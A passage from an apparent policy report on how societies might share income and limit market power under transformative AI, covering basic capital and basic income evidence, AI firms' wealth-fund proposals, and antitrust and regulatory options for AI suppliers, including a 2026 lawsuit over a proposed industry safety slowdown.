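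People can also sell their shares. In 1992, Russia began giving its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies, and many sold them at once for very little, which helped a small group gain control of large firms. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) therefore argues that people should not be able to sell or accumulate their stakes under "universal basic capital". This policy would give everyone a right to a share of capital income, perhaps through a public fund that receives part of large firms' stock. Payments would grow automatically with the capital stock. One proposal in the paper bases each firm's contribution on its sales in the country, so that a firm could not avoid contributing by moving its machines abroad.

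A government can instead leave ownership as it is, tax profits or capital, and pay everyone a basic income. Growiec and colleagues show that in principle this can narrow income differences as much as shared ownership does, but only if the payment keeps up with capital income. Owners would always have a reason to hide their capital, move it or lobby for smaller payments. A tax on AI use, such as a charge per token, might raise a lot of money at first. In Growiec and colleagues' model, that revenue fades in the long run because software becomes plentiful and the income goes to owners of the scarce chips and robots that run it.

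Albrecht objects that a tax on capital hurts workers while firms still need them. If savers insist on 3% after tax and the government takes a quarter of the return, machines must earn 4% before tax. Firms then build fewer machines, so each worker produces less and earns less. A worldwide tax would have the same effect, because savers could still spend more and save less. The objection is strong for the next few years, when profits may also be too small to compensate displaced workers, as in Jackson and Kanik's model. It weakens as wages disappear, because people without wages can only gain from the payment the tax funds.

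Full automation would also make capital easier to move. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, one raises its tax, and the investor puts all new investment in the other. The second country would hold twice as much as the first after about eight years at a 5% return, but after only seven months at a 100% return. Trammell and Patel conclude that an effective tax on capital would need worldwide agreement, which would be harder to reach because the country that attracted the most capital could outgrow all the others. They especially favour heavy taxes on large inheritances, since people seem to care less about what they leave behind than about what they will spend themselves.

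Land and minerals can't be moved to avoid a tax, but they earn only about 5% of world income, so taxing them could not stop inequality from growing. The tax could still pay for a decent minimum of $24,000 a person if output rose tenfold, because that would then take 2.7% of output.

Free public services would reduce the cash a family needs. If the government housed the family in the example, the family would need only $7,800 a year. A government that buys medicine or AI for a whole country can also bargain over the price, while a person who receives cash has to accept a dominant seller's price. But people get less choice with public services, and they depend on officials for both quality and quantity.

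### Evidence from Norway, Alaska and cash payments

More than 90 countries have sovereign wealth funds, according to an opinion piece in Fortune. Norway's is worth about $2 trillion, or roughly $350,000 for each Norwegian, and owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares. The government aims to spend no more than the fund's expected return of 3% a year over time, which comes to about $10,500 a person. This money pays for public services. If it were paid out as cash, a family of three would get $31,500, slightly more than the household in the example needs. The fund shows that a country can own capital on the necessary scale, but Norway built it from oil revenue, which it taxed heavily from early on.

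Alaska also saves part of its oil revenue and has paid a yearly dividend to almost every resident since 1982. In *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (2022), Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with a weighted combination of similar states. They found that the dividend had no measurable effect on total employment, although part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. One likely reason total employment didn't fall is that people spent the money locally, which created jobs. The payment is usually between $1,000 and $2,000, which is far too little to live on.

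Larger payments seem to reduce work somewhat. In an American trial partly funded by Sam Altman, 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years, while a comparison group received $50 a month. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt et al., 2024) reports that recipients worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the comparison group and were 2 percentage points less likely to have a job. This reduction would be a drawback in today's economy, but it would hardly matter if the economy no longer needed the work.

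How long people expect payments to last also matters. In *Universal Basic Income: Short-Term Results from a Long-Term Experiment in Kenya* (2023), Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues compared villages where people expected payments for two years with villages where they expected them for twelve. After two years both groups had received the same amount, but the people expecting twelve years of payments had built up more businesses.

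Sellers could also capture part of a basic income by raising prices. If the income made every customer of the sole coat seller willing to pay $10 more, the price would rise by $5. *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (2022), by Dennis Egger and colleagues, found that prices rose by only about 0.1% on average after Kenyan households received one-off payments totalling about 15% of the local economy's yearly output. Rural Kenya has many small traders, though, so this is weak evidence about an economy with a few dominant sellers.

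None of these programmes tested life without jobs. The recipients lived among people who worked, most could work themselves, and the money came from an economy that ran on human labour.

### What AI companies have proposed

In April 2026, OpenAI published policy ideas that included a public wealth fund. The fund would invest in AI companies and in firms that use AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens, according to the proposal as quoted in Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. The proposal also suggests safety nets that expand automatically, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026). The proposal doesn't specify where the fund's money would come from, and OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the ideas "early and exploratory".

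Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had been more specific in a 2021 essay, *Moore's Law for Everything*. He suggested that large companies hand over shares worth 2.5% of their market value every year. If a fund kept all these shares, it would own 22% of each company after ten years and half after 27.

His latest offer is much smaller. In July 2026, he proposed giving 5% of OpenAI to an American sovereign wealth fund, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Proposes 5% Equity Stake* (2026). Stan's *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (2026) reports that President Trump was already planning to discuss public stakes with AI companies and that Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the public to have half. It adds that no legal mechanism existed for either.

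At the headline's valuation of $850 billion, 5% of OpenAI is worth $42.5 billion, or about $125 for each American. A return of 4% would pay each person $5 a year, and Sanders's 50% would pay $50. A stake in one company can't replace wages unless that company grows to dominate the economy. A fund that owned a small part of every company, as Norway's nearly does, would pay out no matter which firms came to dominate.

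Abdullahi (2026) points out in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* that public stakes also create a conflict of interest. A government that both owns part of an AI company and regulates it loses income when it forces the company to cut prices. The loss would be small with a 5% stake, but it could be decisive if public services or everyone's dividend depended on the company's profits.

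### Making the income hard to withdraw

Someone who lives on a state payment may have no better outside option than a miner in a company town. The miner could at least reduce the company's output by stopping work, but a state that withheld a basic income from people whose work it didn't need would save money. *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), an essay by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, compares such a state to an oil-rich government that can ignore its people because it doesn't depend on their taxes. Norway and Alaska are counterexamples, but both were democracies before they found oil.

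Trammell and Patel think voters could keep control of the state. Redistribution would become easier in one respect, because high incomes would no longer reward hard work. They suggest that people not needed for production might still have power through their ability to cause destruction. Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher whose reply thezvi quotes, answers that people's capacity for violence would lose its value too, and that they would then lose control of the state. The threat of violence would also give a government a reason to watch its citizens closely, so it is a poor way to secure an income.

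Alaska's constitution prevents politicians from spending the principal of its fund, but it does not guarantee the dividend. In 2016, the governor cut the payment by about half, to $1,022, to help close a budget gap. The state's supreme court ruled the next year that the dividend needs the legislature's approval each year, like other spending. Since then, legislators have had to decide how much of the fund's earnings to pay to residents and how much to spend on schools and other services.

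A government can also let a payment lose value without cutting it. In 2010, Iran replaced energy subsidies with a payment of about $45 a month to nearly everyone. The payments were worth more than a quarter of the median household's income, but the government left the amount in rials unchanged for years, and inflation destroyed most of its value. Linking the payments to prices would have prevented this. A government could instead link payments to capital income, which would also give people a share of growth, but the payments would then fall in a slump.

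Wide coverage may protect an income better than a legal right does. The US Supreme Court ruled in *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960) that people who have paid into Social Security, the public pension system, have no property right to their benefits. Yet Congress has rarely cut those benefits, because tens of millions of pensioners vote and most workers expect to receive them. This protection depends on fair elections, so it would fail in the case Drago and Laine fear.

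Several separate sources of income would make people less dependent on any one government or fund. Courts might defend personal accounts as private property even if a legislature cut a public dividend, and a regional fund could keep paying when a national one stopped. Owning a home would also help. In the example, a family without rent or a mortgage needs $7,800 a year plus property tax, so it could survive a cut that would leave a tenant homeless.

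## What antitrust law and regulation can do

People with a secure income would still depend on the companies they buy from. Antitrust law, which Europeans call competition law, lets courts and agencies punish companies for weakening competition, while regulation sets prices or terms in advance. Both developed around companies that dominated one industry, such as oil or telephones, and are harder to apply to a company that makes a little of everything.

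### What the law forbids

Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the American antitrust law of 1890, makes it illegal to monopolise a market. In *United States v. Grinnell* (1966), the Supreme Court ruled that a company breaks this law if it has monopoly power and deliberately acquired or kept it, rather than growing through "a superior product, business acumen, or historic accident". A coat factory that charges $55 because no rival could cover its fixed costs has therefore not broken the law, but it could do so by making shops promise not to stock other companies' coats. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Court said that charging monopoly prices is not illegal in itself, reasoning that the prospect of such prices encourages companies to take risks and innovate.

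Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits firms from abusing a dominant position. Dominance itself is legal in Europe too, but the treaty lists unfair prices as an abuse. The European Commission has rarely brought cases over unfair prices. In one such case, the drug company Aspen promised in 2021 to cut the European prices of six cancer medicines by an average of 73%.

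European law also gives more protection to companies that buy from a dominant rival. In the earlier example, an AI developer charged a competing application company $10 per job for its model and sold its own finished service for $11, so an equally efficient competitor lost money. The US Supreme Court held in *Pacific Bell v. linkLine* (2009) that this kind of squeeze is generally legal if the supplier has no duty to sell to the rival. The EU's highest court treated a similar squeeze as an abuse in *Deutsche Telekom* (2010).

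Both systems ban agreements between competitors to keep prices high, but not high prices that arise without an agreement. Since January 2026, California has also banned companies from coercing others into adopting prices recommended by shared pricing software. Two AI agents that separately learn to avoid a price war would probably break none of these laws.

### A giant that breaks no rule

Suppose the same five companies each made a fifth of every product in a country. None of them would have a monopoly. In the *Alcoa* case (1945), Judge Learned Hand wrote that 90% of a market is enough for a monopoly, that 60% or 64% is doubtful and that 33% is certainly too little. The European Commission considers dominance unlikely below a market share of 40%. Merger law would not apply either if the companies had grown by building their own factories.

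The firms might still charge high prices, because one that cut the price of coats would risk retaliation in bread, insurance and transport. In *Living by the "Golden Rule"* (1994), William Evans and Ioannis Kessides found signs of such restraint among American airlines. Fares were higher on routes where the competing airlines also competed with one another on many others.

A few laws give regulators broader powers. Since 2021, Germany's competition authority has been able to impose special rules on companies it designates as having "paramount significance for competition across markets". It has designated Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft. In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can order changes in a market even if no company has broken the law. Its predecessor used this power in 2009 to make the owner of London's three largest airports sell two of them.

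Powers like these could be used against the five companies, but they make it harder for companies to predict how large they will be allowed to grow. A company that expects to be broken up at a 25% market share has a reason to stop cutting prices when it reaches 24%.

### Deciding what counts as a market

To define a market, economists ask whether a sole seller of a product could profitably raise its price by about 5%. If too many customers would switch to something else, the market must include those alternatives too. When thirty coat makers charge $12.90, a company that took over all of them could easily profit by charging more, so coats count as a market.

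The test can fail once a monopoly exists. The sole coat seller already charges its most profitable price, $55. If it charged 5% more, its daily profit before fixed costs would fall from $2,025 to about $2,017, so a careless court could conclude that coats compete closely with other goods and that the seller has no monopoly. Lawyers call this mistake the cellophane fallacy, after a 1956 case in which the Supreme Court decided that DuPont's cellophane competed with other wrapping materials.

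AI that replaces workers also makes it harder to decide which market a company competes in. A company might do 90% of the accounting that clients buy from AI suppliers, while people still do most accounting. Its lawyers could reasonably argue that it competes with human accountants, so its share is only 20%. As clients stop hiring people, the company becomes a monopolist without changing its behaviour. If a court waits for that to happen, few human accountants may be left to compete with it.

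### Mergers between unrelated businesses

The American antitrust agencies still use the merger guidelines they issued in 2023. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson confirmed this in February 2025, as did the Justice Department, according to Reed Smith's *New FTC and DOJ leadership somewhat surprisingly sticks with 2023 merger guidelines*. Under these guidelines, the agencies presume that a merger is harmful if it raises the Herfindahl-Hirschman index by more than 100 and leaves it above 1,800.

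A merger raises a market's index by twice the product of the two companies' shares of that market. If two coat makers with 20% each merge, the index for coats rises by 800. If a coat maker with 20% buys an insurer with 20%, neither market's index changes. The presumption therefore doesn't apply, though the agencies can still argue that the deal would entrench or extend a dominant position.

American and European officials have disagreed about these conglomerate mergers. In 2001, the Justice Department approved General Electric's purchase of Honeywell, with conditions. The European Commission blocked it, partly because General Electric might bundle its aircraft engines with Honeywell's electronics. An EU court later upheld the ban on other grounds but found that the Commission had not proved the bundling argument.

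The Commission now wants broader grounds to object to mergers of this kind. Goodwin's *Antitrust & Competition Technology 1H 2026 Update* (2026) explains that the Commission's draft merger guidelines treat entrenchment as a separate kind of harm, along with the effects of owning a wide range of products. The Commission would not have to show that a merger shuts out rivals. The draft also broadens the grounds for approval by giving more weight to scale and innovation. Law360's *'Resilience,' Scale Up For Changes In EU Merger Overhaul* reported in September 2026 that the final version was due by the end of the year.

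Critics think this approach punishes size. Reason's *Meet the New FTC* complains that the American guidelines rely on market shares instead of consumer welfare. Buyers can indeed gain when one company sells products that people use together. A company that sells both household robots and the AI that runs them has a reason to keep each cheap, because a lower price for one helps sell the other.

### Buying the staff instead of the company

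In December 2025, Nvidia agreed to license technology from Groq, a start-up that designed competing AI chips, and to hire its founder and other senior staff. US senators Warren and Blumenthal (2026) put the price at $20 billion in a letter to Nvidia, and Reuters later put it at $17 billion. Groq had earlier raised money at a valuation of $3.5 billion.

American law requires companies to report large purchases of shares or assets before completing them. A deal that combines job offers with a licence Groq can also sell to others may not count as a purchase of either. Ferguson said in January 2026 that the FTC was examining whether companies structure such deals to avoid review, but Goodwin notes that the agencies had not challenged one by mid-2026.

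The Justice Department is investigating Nvidia's deal with Groq, according to The Next Web's *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*. The department could seek fines but is unlikely to undo the deal. To win, it would have to show that the deal worked as a merger even though Groq still exists. Nvidia has since paid another start-up, Poolside, $6 billion for a licence and hired 109 of its staff.

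A stricter rule would also do some harm. Engineers benefit when a large company can hire them away, and investors fund start-ups partly because they hope to sell them. Agencies could limit this harm by requiring reports only when a company licenses a rival's main technology and hires much of the rival's technical team at about the same time.

### Workers who lose when buyers gain

Antitrust law protects competition between employers as well as between sellers. In 2015, Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe agreed to pay $415 million to settle claims that they had promised not to recruit one another's staff. The EU issued its first decision against a labour-market cartel in 2025, and Goodwin reports that the Commission is investigating similar promises among companies that build data centres.

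Mergers are harder to judge because the same deal can lower both pay and prices. In 2022, an American court blocked Penguin Random House's purchase of Simon & Schuster because it would have reduced authors' advances for books that publishers expected to sell well. The government did not have to show that readers would pay more. The Commission's draft guidelines would also let it object to a merger that lowers wages, even if customers lose nothing.

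None of this helps someone whose job a machine can do for $2 an hour. A company that replaces its accountants with AI and halves its fees is competing as antitrust law encourages. The law could even block a remedy. In the layoff-trap model, seven firms could all be better off if they agreed not to automate, but that agreement would probably be an illegal cartel.

### Remedies that arrive after the market has moved

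The US government sued Google over its search engine in October 2020, two years before the release of ChatGPT, and the case is still on appeal. AI of a given ability becomes several times cheaper each year, so a remedy that takes six years may apply to a product that few people still buy.

Agencies can act sooner with interim orders, which apply while an investigation continues. From January 2026, Meta barred other companies' general-purpose AI assistants from WhatsApp's business service, leaving only its own. It later let them back in for a fee, but the European Commission thought the fee had much the same effect as the ban. In June, the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access until the case ends or until June 2029, whichever comes first. Goodwin says the Commission had issued only one other interim order under the same law, in 2019.

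Meta calls the order regulatory overreach and plans to appeal. Acting quickly does increase the risk of error. If Meta ultimately wins, its rivals will have had several years of free access that Meta was entitled to charge for.

### Blocking mergers and separating AI supply from its uses

When two coat makers with costs of $10 a coat compete, they charge $40. If they merge, the price rises to $55. Even if the merger reduced the cost of a coat to zero, the merged company would charge $50, so buyers would pay $10 more than before the merger. Merger control also preserves a second supplier, which limits dependence.

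The main objection is that a market may be too small for two companies. With the fixed cost of $1,000 a day from the earlier example, one of the two coat makers would close whether or not they merged. For this reason, American law lets companies defend some mergers on the grounds that one of them is failing. In the AI bust that Wheeler fears, dominant developers could use that defence to buy their rivals.

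Separation would forbid an AI supplier from competing with its customers. Congress imposed a similar rule on railways in 1906, barring them from carrying most goods they produced themselves, mainly because railways owned coal mines that competed with independent ones. *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026) quotes Gail Slater, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, on a similar concern about dominant cloud companies that sell their own AI.

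Separation alone does not lower prices. Suppose coat makers need AI, and each coat costs $10 to make before the AI supplier adds its markup.

| Arrangement | Price of a coat |
|---|---|
| One company supplies the AI and makes the coats | $55.00 |
| One AI supplier and one separate coat maker | $77.50 |
| One AI supplier and many separate coat makers | $55.00 |
| Two AI suppliers and many separate coat makers | $40.00 |

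In the second arrangement, both companies add a markup, so buyers pay more than under a single monopoly. With many coat makers, the price is no lower than before separation, because the AI supplier takes the whole monopoly profit. Adding a second AI supplier saves buyers $15 a coat.

Separation reduces one kind of dependence, since coat makers no longer rely on a supplier that competes for their customers. It could also preserve independent companies that might later develop their own AI. Brookings opposes a ban because AI developers bring unusual skills to applications such as coding.

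### Equal terms and portable data

A milder rule would let a developer sell applications but forbid it from discriminating unreasonably between similar customers. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a research group, proposed this rule in a report, and Brookings supports it. American antitrust law rarely forces a company to deal with its competitors, so Congress would probably have to pass a new law. A 2022 bill, the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, would have imposed similar duties on large platforms, but it did not pass.

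In the example of the AI application, equal terms would not be enough to protect the competitor. The developer could charge its own application the same $10 per job, because it would be paying itself. Since running the application costs another $3, a regulator would also have to keep the developer's price for the application at least $3 above its price for the model. The developer could comply by cutting the model's price to $8. But it could instead raise the application's price from $11 to $13, which would protect the competitor but make buyers pay more.

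Equal access makes customers less dependent on a supplier's goodwill, but it may discourage investment. A developer has less reason to spend billions on a model if its rivals can use it on the same terms to win the best customers. This objection is strongest when a regulator sets the price close to the cost of running the model, and weaker when the developer chooses the price and only has to charge everyone the same. The law would also have to let developers refuse dangerous customers without letting them use safety as an excuse to refuse competitors.

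Data portability makes it easier for customers to leave. Until 1993, an American business that changed its toll-free provider lost its number. V. Brian Viard found in *Do Switching Costs Make Markets More or Less Competitive?* (2007) that AT&T cut its margins on business contracts when these numbers became portable. From 12 January 2027, the EU's Data Act bans cloud companies from charging customers for switching.

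What an AI agent has learned about how a company works is hard to transfer, because it may be useless in another supplier's system. Requiring suppliers to use a common format could solve this, but it could also keep the technology at an early stage. Portable records can also expose other people's private information, such as messages a family received from friends.

### Capping prices

A price cap does the most for buyers when only one supplier can survive. In the coat example, it could lower the price from $55 to about $23 without bankrupting the factory. If an AI supplier charges for both access and use, the regulator would have to cap both fees, or the supplier could raise the uncapped one. Buyers would remain just as dependent on the supplier, perhaps more so, because few companies would enter a market where the price barely covers costs.

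Risky investment makes it hard to choose a fair cap. Suppose a developer spends $10 billion on each of two models and only one succeeds. It has to earn $20 billion above running costs from the successful model to break even. A regulator that looked only at that model would allow it to recover $10 billion plus a normal return, and investors would not take the same risk again. But if the regulator lets the developer recover the cost of every failed model, the developer has little reason to avoid wasteful projects.

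A price cap per token would also mean little if a new model needed a tenth as many tokens for the same job. A supplier could also respond to a low cap by offering a worse model. Caps therefore seem better suited to a slow-moving industry with one supplier than to today's AI market.

### Open models and public supply

Governments can also create alternatives to a dominant supplier, for example by paying for the development of open-weight models. As long as these models are nearly as good as the best closed ones, they limit what developers of closed models can charge. Customers who download an open-weight model also have a copy that no supplier can take away.

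The strongest objection is safety, because people can remove an open model's safeguards and its developer cannot recall the copies. Public money might also discourage private developers from training similar models. And people who use open models still depend on the companies that supply chips. The chipmaker Nvidia has agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, for $12.93 billion. Ten civil society groups, quoted by Bologa, warned European authorities that the deal could replace dependence on models with dependence on chips.

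Public provision means that a government supplies AI itself. Franklin Roosevelt argued that publicly owned power stations would provide a "yardstick" for judging private companies' prices, and Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority in 1933. Private utilities replied that cheap government credit and lower taxes made the comparison unfair. Public AI development has so far been small in scale. In 2025, Swiss public institutions released an open model called Apertus, but it was well behind the leading commercial models.

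A public supplier could sell AI at cost, but taxpayers would have to keep paying to update its models or let them fall behind. If it became the only supplier, a household that received its income from the state would depend on the state for AI as well. A small public supplier that competed with private ones would avoid most of that risk.

### AI inquiries and new rules in late 2026

The inquiries into partnerships between technology companies and AI developers have produced little action. The FTC studied Microsoft's investment in OpenAI and the investments of Amazon and Google in Anthropic. Its staff concluded in January 2025 that these partnerships could make it harder for developers to switch cloud suppliers and could give the investors sensitive information about the developers. In Britain, the CMA decided in 2024 and 2025 that all three partnerships fell outside its merger rules. The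 European Commission concluded in 2024 that Microsoft had not gained lasting control of OpenAI.

The Commission's draft guidelines could help, because they recognise that a minority stake can harm competition even if it doesn't give the investor control.

Regulators have since turned to chips and the distribution of models. Bologa reports that the FTC is investigating Arm, which licenses the basic designs of many processors and has begun to compete with its customers in data-centre chips. The Justice Department is asking whether Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face would tie developers to Nvidia's chips. Nvidia says Hugging Face would stay open to other chipmakers.

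In Europe, the Hugging Face deal may be too small to require approval. A merger normally needs EU approval only if at least two of the companies each have more than €250 million of turnover in the EU, and Hugging Face's revenue is $150 million worldwide. The Commission reviewed Nvidia's purchase of another small company, Run:ai, after Italy referred it. Nvidia challenged the review, and an EU court is due to rule in December 2026.

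No American federal law deals specifically with competition among AI suppliers, and the EU's Digital Markets Act does not list generative AI as a separate service. But the European Commission is applying the Act to services that AI companies rely on. In April 2026, it proposed that Google give other companies' assistants the same access to Android as its own assistant has, and share search data with AI chatbots.

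In June, the European Commission made a preliminary finding that Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should be designated "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act. That status would allow the Commission to require interoperability and the unbundling of services, according to Telecompaper's *Microsoft, AWS named gatekeepers under EU competition law*. Neither service meets the Act's numerical thresholds. The Commission relied partly on the costs of switching and on evidence that AI tools now influence which cloud a business buys, TMTPost reported in *欧盟委员会初步认定AWS及Azure应被列为《数字市场法》守门人*. It planned to finalize the designation in November, according to Stan's *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November* (2026).

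Britain has been more cautious. In March 2026, the Competition and Markets Authority accepted non-binding promises from Amazon and Microsoft to reduce the cost of moving data out of their clouds and to make those clouds work better with rival services. It then opened an investigation into whether Microsoft's software licences steer customers towards its own cloud.

American enforcement has become less predictable. In February 2026, a court struck down an expanded merger-reporting form, and Gail Slater, the Justice Department's antitrust chief, left on the same day. Law360's *FTC Chair Defends Overlapping Antitrust Authorities* reports that a Supreme Court decision has made the FTC as answerable to the White House as the Justice Department is. A president who wants faster AI development could therefore discourage cases at both agencies.

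### When rivals agree to slow down

Competition can push AI companies to take risks they would prefer to avoid, but a joint promise to slow down may be illegal. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to cooperate on slowing AI development for the sake of safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI publicly agreed the same day.

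Six days later, four paying subscribers sued the companies in California (Huamani 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The subscribers argue that a coordinated slowdown would make AI subscriptions less valuable. They accept that each company is free to slow down on its own, and that companies are free to ask the government for regulation or an exemption.

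The subscribers have to prove that there was an agreement. Public support for the same idea is not necessarily a commitment, and under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) a complaint must contain facts that point to an agreement, not just similar behaviour. If the subscribers prove an agreement, safety may be a weak defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that their ban on competitive bidding was justified because low bids would lead to dangerous buildings.

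Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that companies did not need to wait for one, and OpenAI soon said it was working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). The scope of the exemption is unclear. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

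Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that some senators tried to add an antitrust exemption for AI to a defence bill. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one. Godoy (2026) reports in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* that Ferguson, the FTC chair, said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for new rules. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse.

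The suspicion has some economic basis, because companies that slow down together can spend less on training while still selling their current models. But they would lose their lead if others carried on. The best open-weight model was 93 days behind the leaders in early December, so a three-month pause by the leaders could let it catch up. A slowdown would therefore work as a cartel mainly if new rules also held back the companies outside it. A slowdown would probably need the same rules to improve safety, so a request for both regulation and an antitrust exemption is poor evidence of the companies' motives.

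Most antitrust experts on a panel convened by a business group opposed a formal exemption, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026). The most common view was that existing law can handle genuine safety cooperation but that agency guidance would help. One expert noted that industries have long used safety as a cover for standards that restrict competition. Another doubted that agencies have the authority or expertise to weigh safety against competition. A third preferred to regulate AI development directly.

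Several experts suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it would challenge a specific plan. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies can already work together on safety in several ways without a waiver. But companies lack general guidance. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and began asking for ideas on a replacement only in February 2026, according to DLA Piper's *DOJ and FTC seek public input on new competitor collaboration guidelines* (2026). They were still working on the replacement in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

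Direct regulation would avoid much of the legal problem, because companies do not have to agree on a limit if the law sets one. It would need government support, and President Trump rejected the companies' calls for regulation in September.
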